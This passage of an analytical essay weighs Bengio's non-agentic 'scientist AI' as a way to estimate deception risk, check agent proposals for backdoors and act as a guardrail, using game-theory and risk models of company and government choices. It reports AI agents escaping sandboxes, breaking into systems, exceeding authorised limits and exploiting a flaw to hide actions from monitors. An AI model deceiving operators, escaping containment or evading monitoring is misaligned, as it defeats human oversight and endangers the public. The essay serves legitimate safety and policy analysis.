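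Researchers could ask a scientist AI how likely training method M is to yield a model that deceives its operators. They would first have to define deception, for example as the model knowingly giving its operators a false account of its own work at least once in its first year of use. The AI would then base its estimate on the record of similar training methods, trials of M on smaller models, measurements of those models' internal activity, and whatever researchers know about why training produces deception.

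Suppose the record of similar methods suggests a 30% chance that M leads to deception. Researchers then use M to train a small model, which passes five honesty tests. It would have a 90% chance of passing each test if M were a good method and a 30% chance if M led to deception. If the tests are independent, each pass divides the odds of deception by three:

(0.3 / 0.7) × (1/3)⁵ = 1/567, or a probability of about 0.18%

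But M might lead to deception only in large models. Suppose there is a 50% chance of this if M leads to deception at all. A small model trained with M would then pass the tests as often as an honest one. Overall, the small model's chance of passing all five tests is 0.9⁵, or 59%, if M is a good method, and about 30% if it isn't. Passing therefore only halves the odds of deception, which leaves its probability at 18%, a hundred times the earlier estimate. More tests on the small model would hardly lower that probability.

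A predictor that approximates the posterior should account for this shared flaw, just as it should find the common cause behind many posts claiming that the Earth is flat. That would be an advantage over an adviser that simply counts passed tests. Bowkis and colleagues also describe how agents trained for human approval tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Scientist AI would avoid this source of error because it would not be trained for approval.

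But the answer depends heavily on the 50% figure, and there is little data to estimate it from. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster on past generations of models to predict each generation's failures from what developers knew about the one before. A company with ten generations has only nine transitions for the forecaster to learn from. Even if deception had never newly appeared in any of them, a chance as high as 28% per generation could not be ruled out with 95% confidence. Engineers can predict how an unbuilt bridge will behave because they know the laws of mechanics, but nobody knows comparable laws for how training shapes a model's goals. Scientist AI might have to discover them before it could answer confidently.

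The predictor would also give an interval around its answer. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) explains that the predictor could judge statements such as "the probability of harm is between 0.9 and 0.95". Enough computation would settle whether such a statement about the posterior is true. The interval therefore shows how unsure the network is about the correct probability given the evidence. An exact calculation would return a single number, even if the evidence were poor.

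In the example, suppose the network can't determine whether the 50% figure should be 5% or 90%. Its interval for deception would then run from about 2% to 28%. A developer that accepts at most a 1% risk should reject M whether the predictor returns this interval or a firm 18%. If the limit is 10%, the firm 18% still rules M out, but the interval doesn't settle the decision because it extends both below and above the limit. Bengio advises being conservative when the system is unsure.

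The developer's next step would also differ. If the predictor gives a firm 18%, the developer needs new evidence, such as results from using M on a medium-sized model. If the predictor gives a wide interval, the developer might get a better answer from the same evidence by giving the predictor more computing power or training.

The predictor might also come to use a word like "deceives" in a different sense from its users. Bengio said after the talk that he couldn't completely rule out this kind of drift. He suggested testing whether the predictor's meanings match those of an ordinary language model. Without such a test, users could misread an honest low probability of deception, because the predictor might be estimating something other than what they mean by the word.

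### Judging proposals and inventing them

Ideas are easy to come up with where agents can try hundreds of them, so a system that only judges ideas could still save a lot of work. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only in long tasks, where each experiment takes days. They propose a forecaster that predicts whether a method will work before anyone runs it, and scientist AI is well suited to making such predictions.

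A predictor can be useful for choosing which methods to test without being very accurate. Suppose agents propose 150 methods, of which three work, and a laboratory can test only ten. Picking at random gives it a 19% chance of testing at least one that works. If a predictor can place all three in the top 30, picking ten of those at random raises the chance to 72%.

Judgement alone is less useful when every proposal is bad. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues received plenty of sound criticism but did not find a better research design. Human researchers might have used the same criticism well, but the new ideas would then have come from them. Working out how to build a safe superintelligent agent requires an invention, which a probability alone cannot provide. Scientist AI's design does include one component that proposes explanations and another that proposes experiments, but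 proposing a design for a superintelligent agent would be a much larger job.

A laboratory could have scientist AI check an untrusted agent's proposals, but the predictor would have to recognise a back door written by a very capable programmer. Taking only a short description of each idea from the agent and having people write the code would be safer. A back door is much harder to hide in two pages of explanation than in ten thousand lines of code, although the idea itself could still be deliberately harmful. Having people write the code would also give up much of the speed that makes agents attractive. If the predictor-based agent worked, it could both propose ideas and write the code, and researchers would have less need for an untrusted agent.

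### Help for capability research

Scientist AI could answer questions about capability as easily as questions about alignment. A company could ask for the probability that a given method yields a model that writes better code, and skip the training runs that would probably fail.

Alignment research might still gain more. Bowkis and colleagues point out that capability researchers can usually measure what they want, so they can train a model, test it and adjust. They would have less use for a careful judge. Suppose judging what results mean takes up 60% of the time in alignment research and 20% in capability research, and scientist AI halves that time. Ten years of alignment research then takes seven, and five years of capability research takes four and a half. Alignment research gains more, but the dangerous system still arrives two and a half years before the method for making it safe. To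 close that gap, scientist AI would need to speed up alignment research much more, or be combined with something that slows capability research.

LawZero could limit the problem by giving access only to safety researchers or by refusing questions about capability. But many results advance both safety and capability. If a company can make its next model behave well with less training data, it can probably release the model sooner. A design for a safe superintelligent agent would be the most dangerous result to publish, because someone could use it to build the agent without the parts that make it safe.

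### What an honest "unknown" is worth

The predictor's answer might often be "unknown". Bengio regards this as an advantage, since current models are often overconfident. In his talk, he describes treating a probability near 1 as "true", one near 0 as "false", and anything in between as "unknown". An answer of "unknown" could stop a developer from releasing a model on the basis of a persuasive but mistaken safety report, the failure that Bowkis and colleagues fear.

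For a regulator, the value of an "unknown" from a scientist AI depends on who has the burden of proof. If the law requires a developer to show that the risk is below a limit, "unknown" means the developer may not go ahead. If the regulator has to show that the model is dangerous, the release can proceed despite the same answer. An "unknown" about every training method also wouldn't help a developer choose a safer one.

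Bengio argues that, with enough data and computation, the predictor will not lie when it is confident, but it may withhold things it knows. In the worst case, it would confirm only what people could already have worked out. That is acceptable in a guardrail, which can block an action whenever the predictor is unsure, but it would be a serious weakness in an adviser meant to help researchers discover what they don't know.

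An "unknown" gives a cautious developer a reason to stop, but the developer could also ask the predictor which experiment would reduce the uncertainty most. For method M, that might be the medium-sized training run. The developer would have to pay for the run and wait for the result while its competitors carried on.

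## Whether AI companies would adopt it without a legal requirement

A company that chooses a safer design pays the full cost, but part of the benefit goes to its competitors and the public. Bengio thinks this explains why AI companies take risks they would otherwise avoid. He told 80,000 Hours that their behaviour is "locally rational", because a company that held back a dangerous model would fall out of the race and become irrelevant. He compared their situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

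### Two companies

Suppose two companies share a market worth 100, and each has to sell either agents or scientist AI. If they choose alike, each earns 50. If only one sells agents, most customers go to it, so it earns 80 and the other earns 20. Each company that sells agents also adds an expected accident loss of 10 to both companies, since an accident can lead to stolen data or turn the public against the whole industry. With these invented numbers, a company's profit is:

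| The company sells | Competitor sells scientist AI | Competitor sells agents |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | 50 | 10 |
| Agents | 70 | 30 |

A company makes more profit from agents whatever its competitor sells. It makes 70 instead of 50 if the competitor sells scientist AI, and 30 instead of 10 if the competitor sells agents. So both companies sell agents and make 30 each, although they would make 50 each if both sold scientist AI. Convincing their managers that agents cause accidents wouldn't change this, because the profit figures already include losses from accidents.

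The outcome depends on how much revenue a company gains by being the only one to sell agents. Call this gain g, so that the only seller of agents earns 50 + g and the other company earns 50 − g. In the table, g is 30. If the competitor sells scientist AI, choosing agents changes a company's profit by

(50 + g − 10) − 50 = g − 10

If the competitor sells agents, the change is

(50 − 20) − (50 − g − 10) = g − 10

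Scientist AI is therefore the better choice for a company when g is below 10, whatever its competitor sells. If g is 8 and the competitor sells scientist AI, the company makes 50 by selling scientist AI or 48 by selling agents. If the competitor sells agents, the company makes 32 by selling scientist AI or 30 by selling agents.

The model counts only the companies' profits, not the value customers get from agents or the harm accidents do to everyone else, so it can't show whether the world would be better off without agents. But it does show that two companies can both prefer a world without agents and still build them.

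It also assumes that the companies choose only once. If they chose again every year and could see each other's choices, each could offer to hold back for as long as the other did. A company that broke this arrangement would gain 20 in the first year (70 instead of 50) and lose 20 in every later year (30 instead of 50). A company that expected the competition to go on for years would then do better by holding back.

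A company might instead expect whoever builds a superintelligent system first to win for good, in which case it would have no reason to worry about later years. In an open letter, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) writes that each American company believes it must get there first because only it would use the technology morally. The money at stake is also enormous. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues cites an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion.

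### What could change the choice

One answer from proponents of scientist AI is to reduce how much performance, money or time a developer gives up by choosing this safer design. The model so far includes only lost sales. If scientist AI also costs c more to build and run, a company will choose it when g + c is below 10.

Bengio expects c to be small. Scientist AI could use the same kinds of neural network and optimization methods as current models, and mostly the same raw data. It would also benefit from other researchers' improvements, such as better memory. Only the training objective and the way developers prepare the data would change. But his proof requires training from scratch, which would cost billions of dollars at full scale. The fallback, fine-tuning an existing model, would cost less but lose the proof's guarantee.

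Frontier developers already pay for large training runs, so their main cost may be the risk of wasting one on a method that fails. But even if c were zero, a company that expected to lose 30 in sales would still choose agents.

Scientist AI would also reduce g if, as Bengio expects, learning cause and effect made it more capable. It should then cope better with unfamiliar situations. For example, a model that has learned only that wet streets and umbrellas go together will wrongly expect umbrellas in a town that washes its streets every morning, while a model that knows rain causes both will not. Customers would probably pay for that reliability.

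LawZero has found that this advantage will be hard to test. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that most open models score worse on standard benchmarks after any fine-tuning, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. So if a model scored worse after LawZero fine-tuned it to be more honest, that wouldn't show that honesty had made it less capable.

Better predictions would also do little to reduce g if customers mainly want a system that acts. The predictor-based agent addresses this demand more directly because it would compete in the same market as ordinary agents. If it worked as well as they do and cost about the same, g and c would both be close to zero, and even a small reduction in accidents would be enough for companies to choose it.

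Liability could also make accidents more expensive for AI companies. The company in the model considers only the 10 that its agents cost it, and ignores the 10 they cost its competitor and any harm to the public. If the harm to the public were 15 and courts made the company pay for all three, its agents would cost it 35, more than the 30 it gains by selling them. The company would still be free to choose another design if that prevented accidents more cheaply than scientist AI.

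According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a White House task force is examining whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable. Insurance could also help if insurers charge less for safer designs, because it turns a rare, large loss into a yearly premium that managers notice.

Liability is weakest for the worst accidents, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $10 billion. If people lost control of AI altogether, there might be no courts to enforce liability.

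The remaining answer is to change the law. In the model, either a ban on selling agents or a penalty of more than 20 for selling them would make scientist AI the better choice. Both companies should welcome such a law, because each would make 50 instead of 30. So a company can sincerely ask for a rule that it wouldn't follow on its own.

These measures work better together. An improvement that reduced g from 30 to 12 would not change either company's choice by itself, but liability would then only have to raise a company's own expected loss from 10 to 13, instead of to more than 30.

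### Why no company had tried it

On the podcast, Wiblin doubted that scientist AI would be more capable, because if it were, companies would already be spending more on it. Bengio replied that companies didn't really understand what he was doing, and that this was partly his fault because he had not yet published the mathematics. He also said that companies had enough money to try something different, but competition was so fierce that they gave all their attention to small changes to their current recipe. He did not attribute this to bad will.

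In April, companies had a good reason to ignore the idea, because the mathematics hadn't been published. That reason no longer holds. By July, LawZero had a formal safety case for the predictor, as Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported. If companies still ignore the idea after they have had time to study it, that will count in favour of Wiblin's doubt. It won't be decisive, because Bengio's point about attention would still apply, and a proof that the predictor is safe doesn't show whether it would sell.

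Bengio also thinks that people at AI companies underestimate the danger. In Goldman (2026), *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, he says that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good, which encourages them to see their own work as beneficial. He calls this motivated cognition and says he experienced it in his own career. In the model, a company that would lose 35 from its own agents but expects to lose 10 will choose agents by mistake. Better evidence of danger could change that company's choice, but not the choice of a company that already estimates its own losses correctly.

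Wiblin suggested that a trailing company has more reason than the leader to gamble on scientist AI. A leader that moved a fifth of its staff to the project could lose its lead if the project failed. A trailing company risks less and might take the lead. If the project has a 10% chance of earning 100, it is worth 10 on average. If diverting staff would cost the leader 20 and the trailing company 3, only the trailing company should try it.

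Bengio called the idea plausible, but neither of them named a company that might do it. He was more interested in a coalition of governments, which might want to leap ahead with a safe method because safety is a public good. A company that is behind would be gambling mainly on capability, since safety alone would not win back its customers. It might just as well gamble on a different, more capable but less safe method.

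Such a company might also settle for a small market. Suppose its agents are so much worse than the leader's that it would earn only 25 when both sell agents. After accident losses of 20, it would make 5. If it sold scientist AI instead, it would earn 20 and lose 10 to the leader's accidents, leaving 10, so it should switch. But the leader would then be the only one selling agents, and its profit would rise from 55 to 70, so the switch would give it no reason to stop.

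### Voluntary restraint in 2026

Companies slowed down several times in 2026 without a law requiring it. But in February, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safety conditions for developing its models, and dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. A company that keeps such a pledge while its competitor carries on accepts the 10 in the table.

OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. In July, a swarm of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI paused again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

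OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some of them reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. It resumed training on 1 October after fixing the flaws they found. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August, after its models broke into three organisations' systems during tests.

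OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra weeks before its planned commercial release in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI acted on these test results, though it did so soon after several accidents.

Anthropic's most recent delay is better evidence that a company will hold back without an accident forcing it to. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety incident had caused the delay and he would extend it if security had not improved enough. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects are continuing, which he says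 will make up for some of the lost time.

The company could afford to wait, since it had just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. It may also have faced pressure from its own staff. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, says many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release.

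There is no clear evidence that any of these decisions reduced a company's market share. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half in the quarter that included the August pause and most of the September one. The pauses could still reduce sales later, because a delay in training affects sales only when the next model comes out late. Shelving the release probably did the most commercial harm, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how many customers the company lost as a result.

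A pause is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up agents. After a six-week pause, a company that had been three months ahead of its competitor would still be ahead, and one that had been a month ahead would be about two weeks behind. Either company then goes back to selling agents, whereas a company that switched to scientist AI would lose sales for as long as customers preferred agents. So the pauses show that companies will accept some delay to make their agents safer, but are weak evidence that any company would replace its agents.

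Companies have also made promises together. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within a nine-hour span on 12 September. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. They promised to monitor their models, have internal teams and outside auditors check the monitoring, and have a board committee at each company oversee the results.

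The accord is voluntary. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it creates no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

A promise without a penalty doesn't change the numbers in the table. Audits could still help if they let each company see whether the others were holding back, which would make joint restraint easier. But under the accord, the auditors' reports go to the company's own board, so competitors may never see them. The accord also includes no commitment to stop selling agents.

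A firmer agreement could be illegal. Six days after the four companies endorsed a slower pace, subscribers to their chatbots sued them. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers argue antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to slow down, though they don't object to a company doing so on its own. If a court accepts this argument, companies will be forbidden to agree on a slowdown that would leave them all better off, and will only be able to slow down alone, which hurts them most. The complaint cites a July statement in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and suggested that the government could enable companies to discuss slowing down.

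By the end of November, the companies were asking more openly for legislation. In an essay that Ya Libnan quotes, Amodei wrote, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Eleven weeks after his first call for a slower pace, there were still no new laws. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

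Either motive could explain the companies' behaviour. A law that bound both companies in the model would raise their profits from 30 to 50, and a law that kept out a third company might also raise them. Anthropic's current delay is some evidence that it is sincere, because the delay holds back only Anthropic. But a company can sincerely want a slower race without intending to leave it.

### Adopting a guardrail

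A company that buys a guardrail can still sell agents, so it keeps g. Suppose a guardrail prevents 70% of the accidents that a company's agents would cause, which reduces the expected loss to each company from those agents from 10 to 3. If the guardrail costs 4, including the delays from false alarms, the company that buys it gains 7 − 4 = 3 whatever its competitor does. If both companies buy one, each makes 50 − 3 − 3 − 4 = 40 instead of 30. In this case, each company has reason to buy a guardrail without a law or an agreement.

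A more expensive guardrail would bring back a smaller version of the dilemma. If it cost 9, a company that bought it would lose 2 overall, so neither would buy it. Yet if both bought it, each would make 35 instead of 30. The dilemma arises whenever the guardrail costs between 7 and 14, because each company ignores the 7 that its guardrail saves the other.

Using a scientist AI to monitor an agent might not cost companies much more than they pay already. Wiblin estimated that a scientist AI as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing cost. Bengio agreed, but added that using a full-size language model as the monitor also doubles it. He expects companies to adopt a guardrail much sooner than a new kind of model, because a guardrail adds to their existing systems and demands less of their attention.

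Companies responded to this year's accidents by spending on controls of this kind. OpenAI restricted internet access and improved its monitoring, and Anthropic moved staff to safeguards, but there is more to do. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports on a review of OpenAI's internal systems by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this. Scientist AI would not have helped with that flaw, because a guardrail can only assess the actions it receives.

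Scientist AI would also have to be better value than the monitors companies already have. If a company's monitor has reduced its expected loss from 10 to 4, and scientist AI would reduce it to 3, the company should be willing to pay at most 1 more for scientist AI than it pays now. Wiblin said that, as far as he could tell, Anthropic had chosen Mythos to monitor itself because Mythos was smarter than the alternatives. If other companies choose monitors the same way, an independent and honest monitor will have trouble finding buyers until it is nearly as capable as the models it checks. An outside auditor could push a company towards a more independent monitor, but the White House accord doesn't say what auditors must test.

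Wide use of guardrails would make replacement less likely. The guardrail that costs 4 reduces what a company's own agents cost it in accidents and protection from 10 to 7, so g would have to fall below 7 before scientist AI became the better product to sell. LawZero's first product could therefore succeed commercially and leave companies with less reason to give up agents.

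## Why one safe system does not stop others from building agents

If one company switched to scientist AI, its competitors could keep building agents, and a single uncontrolled superintelligent agent might cause a global disaster. The world's safety would then depend on the least careful developer capable of building one, and another company's safe system would not make that developer more careful.

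Bengio acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that "technical safety is not sufficient". He said governments would still have to regulate after somebody found a safe method, because some companies would be "willing to do the bad thing". In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe developers who cut corners because of competition, and also people who might knowingly release self-replicating agents for profit, to do harm, or because they want AI to replace humanity. A cheap and capable scientist AI might win over a developer who cuts corners, but it offers nothing to someone who wants a dangerous agent.

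AI companies use much the same argument to defend building agents. Wiblin, paraphrasing what he takes to be Anthropic's view, said the company thinks its future work should probably be illegal but feels it has to go ahead because others would otherwise do it even more dangerously. Every company except the least careful can truthfully say that some competitor would be more dangerous, and even the least careful may well believe it.

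*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the safe developer would also be behind, because an AI has to act on the world to learn what causes what. Gwern similarly claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools. But a careless developer can cause a disaster even when the safe one is ahead.

### Ten developers

Suppose n developers are building agents, and each has an independent chance p of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is

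P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With invented numbers, and assuming that a developer who switches to scientist AI becomes harmless, this gives:

| Developers still building agents | Yearly risk from each | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 18.3% |
| 9 | 2% | 16.6% |
| 5 | 2% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 4% | 18.5% |

The first company to switch reduces the total risk by less than two percentage points. If five switch and the other five carry on as before, the risk falls by almost half. In the last row, the remaining five take over the market and their risk doubles, which cancels the gain. If their risk rose only to 3%, the total would be 14.1%, and about half of the gain would remain.

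Doubling is plausible, because Bengio and colleagues expect both the chance and the severity of losing control to grow with the computing power that goes into agents. If customers' money moves to the remaining five companies and pays for larger models, most of the danger moves there too. But the companies that switched would need many chips for scientist AI, which would leave fewer for agents while chips are scarce.

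The risk also grows over time. If each developer has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, five developers have a 64% chance of causing at least one within ten years, and ten developers have an 87% chance.

Developers are not equally careful, so which ones switch to scientist AI matters more than how many do. Suppose nine developers each have a yearly risk of 0.5% and a tenth has a risk of 10%, for a combined risk of 14.0%. The combined risk falls to 10% if all nine careful developers switch, but to 4.4% if only the careless one does. The careful developers are probably the ones most interested in scientist AI.

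Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Bengio and colleagues blame the danger on training methods that frontier developers share, so the same flaw could affect all of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared methods are badly flawed, in which case each developer has a 20% chance of causing a disaster in the first year, and that otherwise there is no danger. Each developer's overall risk is still 2%. The chance of at least one disaster is then

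0.1 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 8.9%

for ten developers and 6.7% for five. The total is lower than under independence, but persuading half the developers to switch now removes only a quarter of it. One point in favour of a shared flaw is that a small accident at one company can warn all the others.

The table also keeps the number of capable developers fixed. If five switch and five newcomers then learn to build equally dangerous agents, the risk returns to 18.3%.

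For the same reason, a modest safeguard that every developer adopts can reduce risk more than a perfect one that only half adopt. If all ten developers used a guardrail that prevented 70% of disasters, each would have a risk of 0.6% and the total would be 5.8%, compared with the 9.6% that remains when five switch. The guardrail has a similar weakness, though, because the least careful developer is also the least likely to use it.

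### What a working alternative could change

Proponents of scientist AI can reply that a working system would affect other developers indirectly. Bengio and colleagues hope it would make global coordination easier, because countries that restricted agents would give up less. Suppose agents are worth 100 to a country, and a treaty restricting them would spare it an expected loss of 40. The country would refuse to sign if it had to give up the full 100. If scientist AI could supply 70 of that, the country would accept, because it would give up only 30 to avoid a loss of 40.

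This argument is good for civilian benefits, but the missing 30 might be mostly military, and better medicine would not reassure a government that suspects its rival of building autonomous weapons. Bengio and colleagues say national security is one of the forces behind the race, which they compare to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when both superpowers risked nuclear war for a strategic advantage. Both governments understood that danger far better than most governments now understand AI. So a treaty would also need a way to detect cheating, and Bengio says too few researchers are working on one.

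The reply is more convincing within a single country. Bengio thinks that if somebody demonstrated AI that was both competitive and safe, a government could more easily require every developer to prove its system safe to independent scientists. Such a rule would apply directly to careless developers, but a government would still have to be willing to pass it. In The Times of Israel's *‘We’re losing control,’ AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges public to be aware*, an AFP report from September, Bengio insists that all firms, especially American ones, must comply with future restrictions. The report also notes that President Trump had just dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

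Bengio wants companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable AI, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He is not relying on scientist AI alone to change minds.

A working scientist AI would also disprove the claim that building agents is the only way to get the benefits of AI. Bengio says companies "don't have a choice" now because they don't know how to stay competitive while building systems with strong safety guarantees. If they knew how, a company that kept building unsafe agents would find it harder to justify that to its staff, the public, or a court deciding whether it had been negligent.

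One safe system takes away a company's excuse that nobody knows how to build safe AI. The company can still use the excuse in Wiblin's paraphrase, that its competitors will build agents whatever it does.

The remaining indirect benefit is that scientist AI could help defenders. LawZero includes cybersecurity among the fields in which it expects scientist AI to speed up research. A predictor could estimate which parts of a bank's software are likely to contain a flaw, and engineers could repair them before a rogue agent found them. The big advantage of this reply over the others is that it doesn't require the careless developer to cooperate. If better defences halved the chance that each of the ten developers causes a disaster, the total risk would fall from 18.3% to 9.6%, the same improvement as if five companies switched.

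But halving the risk could take a lot of repair work. Suppose the bank's software has 500 flaws, any of which would let an agent in, and a rogue agent has a 1% chance of finding each one. The agent will almost certainly get in. If engineers repair 90% of the flaws, it still has a 39% chance of getting in, and they have to repair 99% to bring that down to 5%. Attackers could also use the same predictor to look for flaws, and they would need to find only one. Software repairs also don't help against an agent that gets its way by persuading people, which Bengio also warned about in the AFP interview.

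### A superintelligent agent for defence

If these measures fail, Bengio and colleagues think humanity might need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one. They imagine, for example, that hostile actors could create a rogue agent by converting a non-agentic AI, which might be a scientist AI.

Scientist AI, a non-agentic system, was meant to show that the world could do without powerful agents, so it is strange that its developers end up asking for a defender that is the most powerful agent of all. They may still be right, but the argument for the defender needs premises that the argument for scientist AI did not.

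The case for building a superintelligent defender depends first on weaker defenses not being enough. People can sometimes cut off the computers and electricity that a rogue agent needs. Bengio and colleagues also describe making agents less dangerous by limiting them to one field, a few kinds of action or short plans. A collection of these limited agents might be able to stop most attacks, but would probably struggle against an agent that combined hacking, bribery and persuasion in a single long plan. The case for a superintelligent defender is therefore plausible, but only for the worst attacks.

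The defender also has to exist before the rogue agent does its damage. The defender's makers would therefore have to join the race to superintelligence and get there no later than the least careful developer, despite spending extra time on safety.

Above all, the defender must be less dangerous than the threat it removes. If the yearly chance of disaster from rogue agents is 9.6%, as with five remaining developers, and the defender would prevent half of those disasters, it is worth having if its own yearly chance of causing a disaster is below about 5%. If a treaty has already reduced the danger from rogue agents to 1% a year, the defender's own risk must be below about 0.5%. The better a treaty works, the safer the defender has to be, so it makes most sense as a last resort after coordination has failed, which is also when its makers would have the least time to make it safe.

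These figures count only disasters that happen with or without the defender's help, and leave out how other countries would respond to the defender. To stop a rogue agent running on foreign computers, the defender might have to break into them, which is hard to distinguish from an attack. A rival government that saw this would have a strong reason to build its own defender, perhaps in a hurry.

### Who would control the defender

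Bengio and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that peace is stable when each side can destroy the other, and that large differences in power have generally gone badly for the weaker side. They were warning about humans facing a superintelligent AI, but whoever controlled an agent that could defeat every other agent would have the same kind of advantage over everyone else.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a worldwide dictatorship built with AI is probably even more likely than loss of control, now that he sees a technical way to avoid losing control. A guarantee that an agent has no hidden goals does not reduce this risk, because an honest agent would carry out a dictator's stated goals.

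He would give control to a coalition of governments, perhaps ten of them, under a treaty with verification. The governments would promise to develop AI safely, not to use it to dominate others, and to share the benefits. Companies could do some of the work, but governments would have the final say. He would start with democracies and eventually include the whole world. If one member were a "bad apple", the others could outvote it.

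In theory, voting offers a lot of protection. If each of ten governments has an independent 10% chance of wanting to abuse the agent, the chance that at least six do is about one in 7,000, compared with one in ten for a single government in sole control. But votes only matter while the country that houses the computers respects them. If that country could seize the agent, the risk would again be close to one in ten. The governments' risks also aren't independent, since the same war or economic crisis can affect all of them.

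Wiblin also said the members might work together to oppress everyone outside the coalition, or their leaders might cooperate against their own citizens. He suggested a company might be no worse, because it at least has no army. Bengio replied that the members' commitments would have to be very clear, and admitted there was no guarantee.

Control also conflicts with speed. A rogue agent could do its damage in minutes, before ten governments could meet. They would have to authorise the defender in advance to act on its own judgement, so any vote would come after it had decided how to respond.

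No such coalition exists. The closest thing to one is the CAN$300 million that Canada and Germany jointly awarded LawZero in September, as The Times of Israel reported. The two democracies are funding research, but that doesn't settle who would command an agent built from it.

### Copies of the predictor

A careless developer that could copy the safe system might not need to build its own. Turning the copy into an agent would take only a fairly short program, as with the agent Bengio plans.

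A commenter on Bengio and colleagues' post announcing the 2025 paper argues that a chess model that only classifies moves by quality becomes a player as soon as somebody plays its top-rated moves, with no change to the model itself. Another commenter replies that training matters more, because a system is more likely to become a dangerous agent if its developers reward it for outcomes in the world. Both can be right, because a predictor turned into an agent this way might be less likely than an ordinary agent to have hidden goals but could still do great harm in pursuing the goals its new owner gave it.

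Publishing a very capable predictor could therefore leave the world worse off. Suppose five of the ten developers switch to scientist AI, but the published predictor lets ten other groups build agents they could not have built otherwise. Fifteen groups would then be building agents, and at 2% each, the yearly chance of disaster would be 26.1%, up from 18.3% before anyone switched.

The owner could instead keep the predictor on its own computers and let customers send it questions. The owner could then look for customers who keep asking what to do next and reporting what happened. A scientist using the predictor to plan experiments would do much the same, but more slowly, since a laboratory result can take weeks and a computer command takes seconds. A limit on rapid sequences of questions would therefore hinder most agents built from the predictor without affecting many scientists. The limit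 would not help if somebody stole the predictor.

Secrecy would also make it harder for outside scientists to check that the predictor is honest, and it would leave countries that had given up agents in return for access dependent on whoever owned the computers.

The danger added by a copy of the predictor depends on what people can already get. LawZero's early guardrail may be a fine-tuned version of an open model. If so, releasing it would add little danger, because anyone can already download the open model and run it as an agent. The added danger becomes serious when the predictor is more capable than any freely available agent, which is also when it would be most useful.

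## Scientist AI as the permitted exception when agents are restricted

People would more easily accept a ban on powerful agents if they could still legally get much of what they want from AI. Scientist AI is an obvious candidate for an exception, because its makers intend it to be highly capable without goals of its own.

Nuclear arms control has a similar exception. In The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, Bengio compares governing AI to managing nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids all but five of its members to have nuclear weapons, but it recognises every member's right to nuclear power, under inspection. This exception gave countries a reason to join, but it is also the treaty's best-known weakness, because enriching uranium for a power station takes well over half the work of enriching it for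 a bomb.

The value of permitting scientist AI during a pause on new agents depends on what a country would have without it, which could still include the AI people already use. Suppose existing AI is worth 60 units to a country, and by the end of the pause new agents would raise that to 100, while scientist AI would raise it to 75. Permitting scientist AI then recovers 15 of the 40 units the country gives up by forgoing new agents.

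Bengio has pointed to greater use of existing models as another way to recover some of the loss. He told CBS News that most computing power now goes into training future models, not into using existing ones for the benefit of society. If training takes 60% of the chips, stopping it would free enough to run two and a half times as many copies of today's models. So scientist AI has to offer something that more use of existing models can't, such as trustworthy probabilities in medical research.

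### What the proposals would restrict

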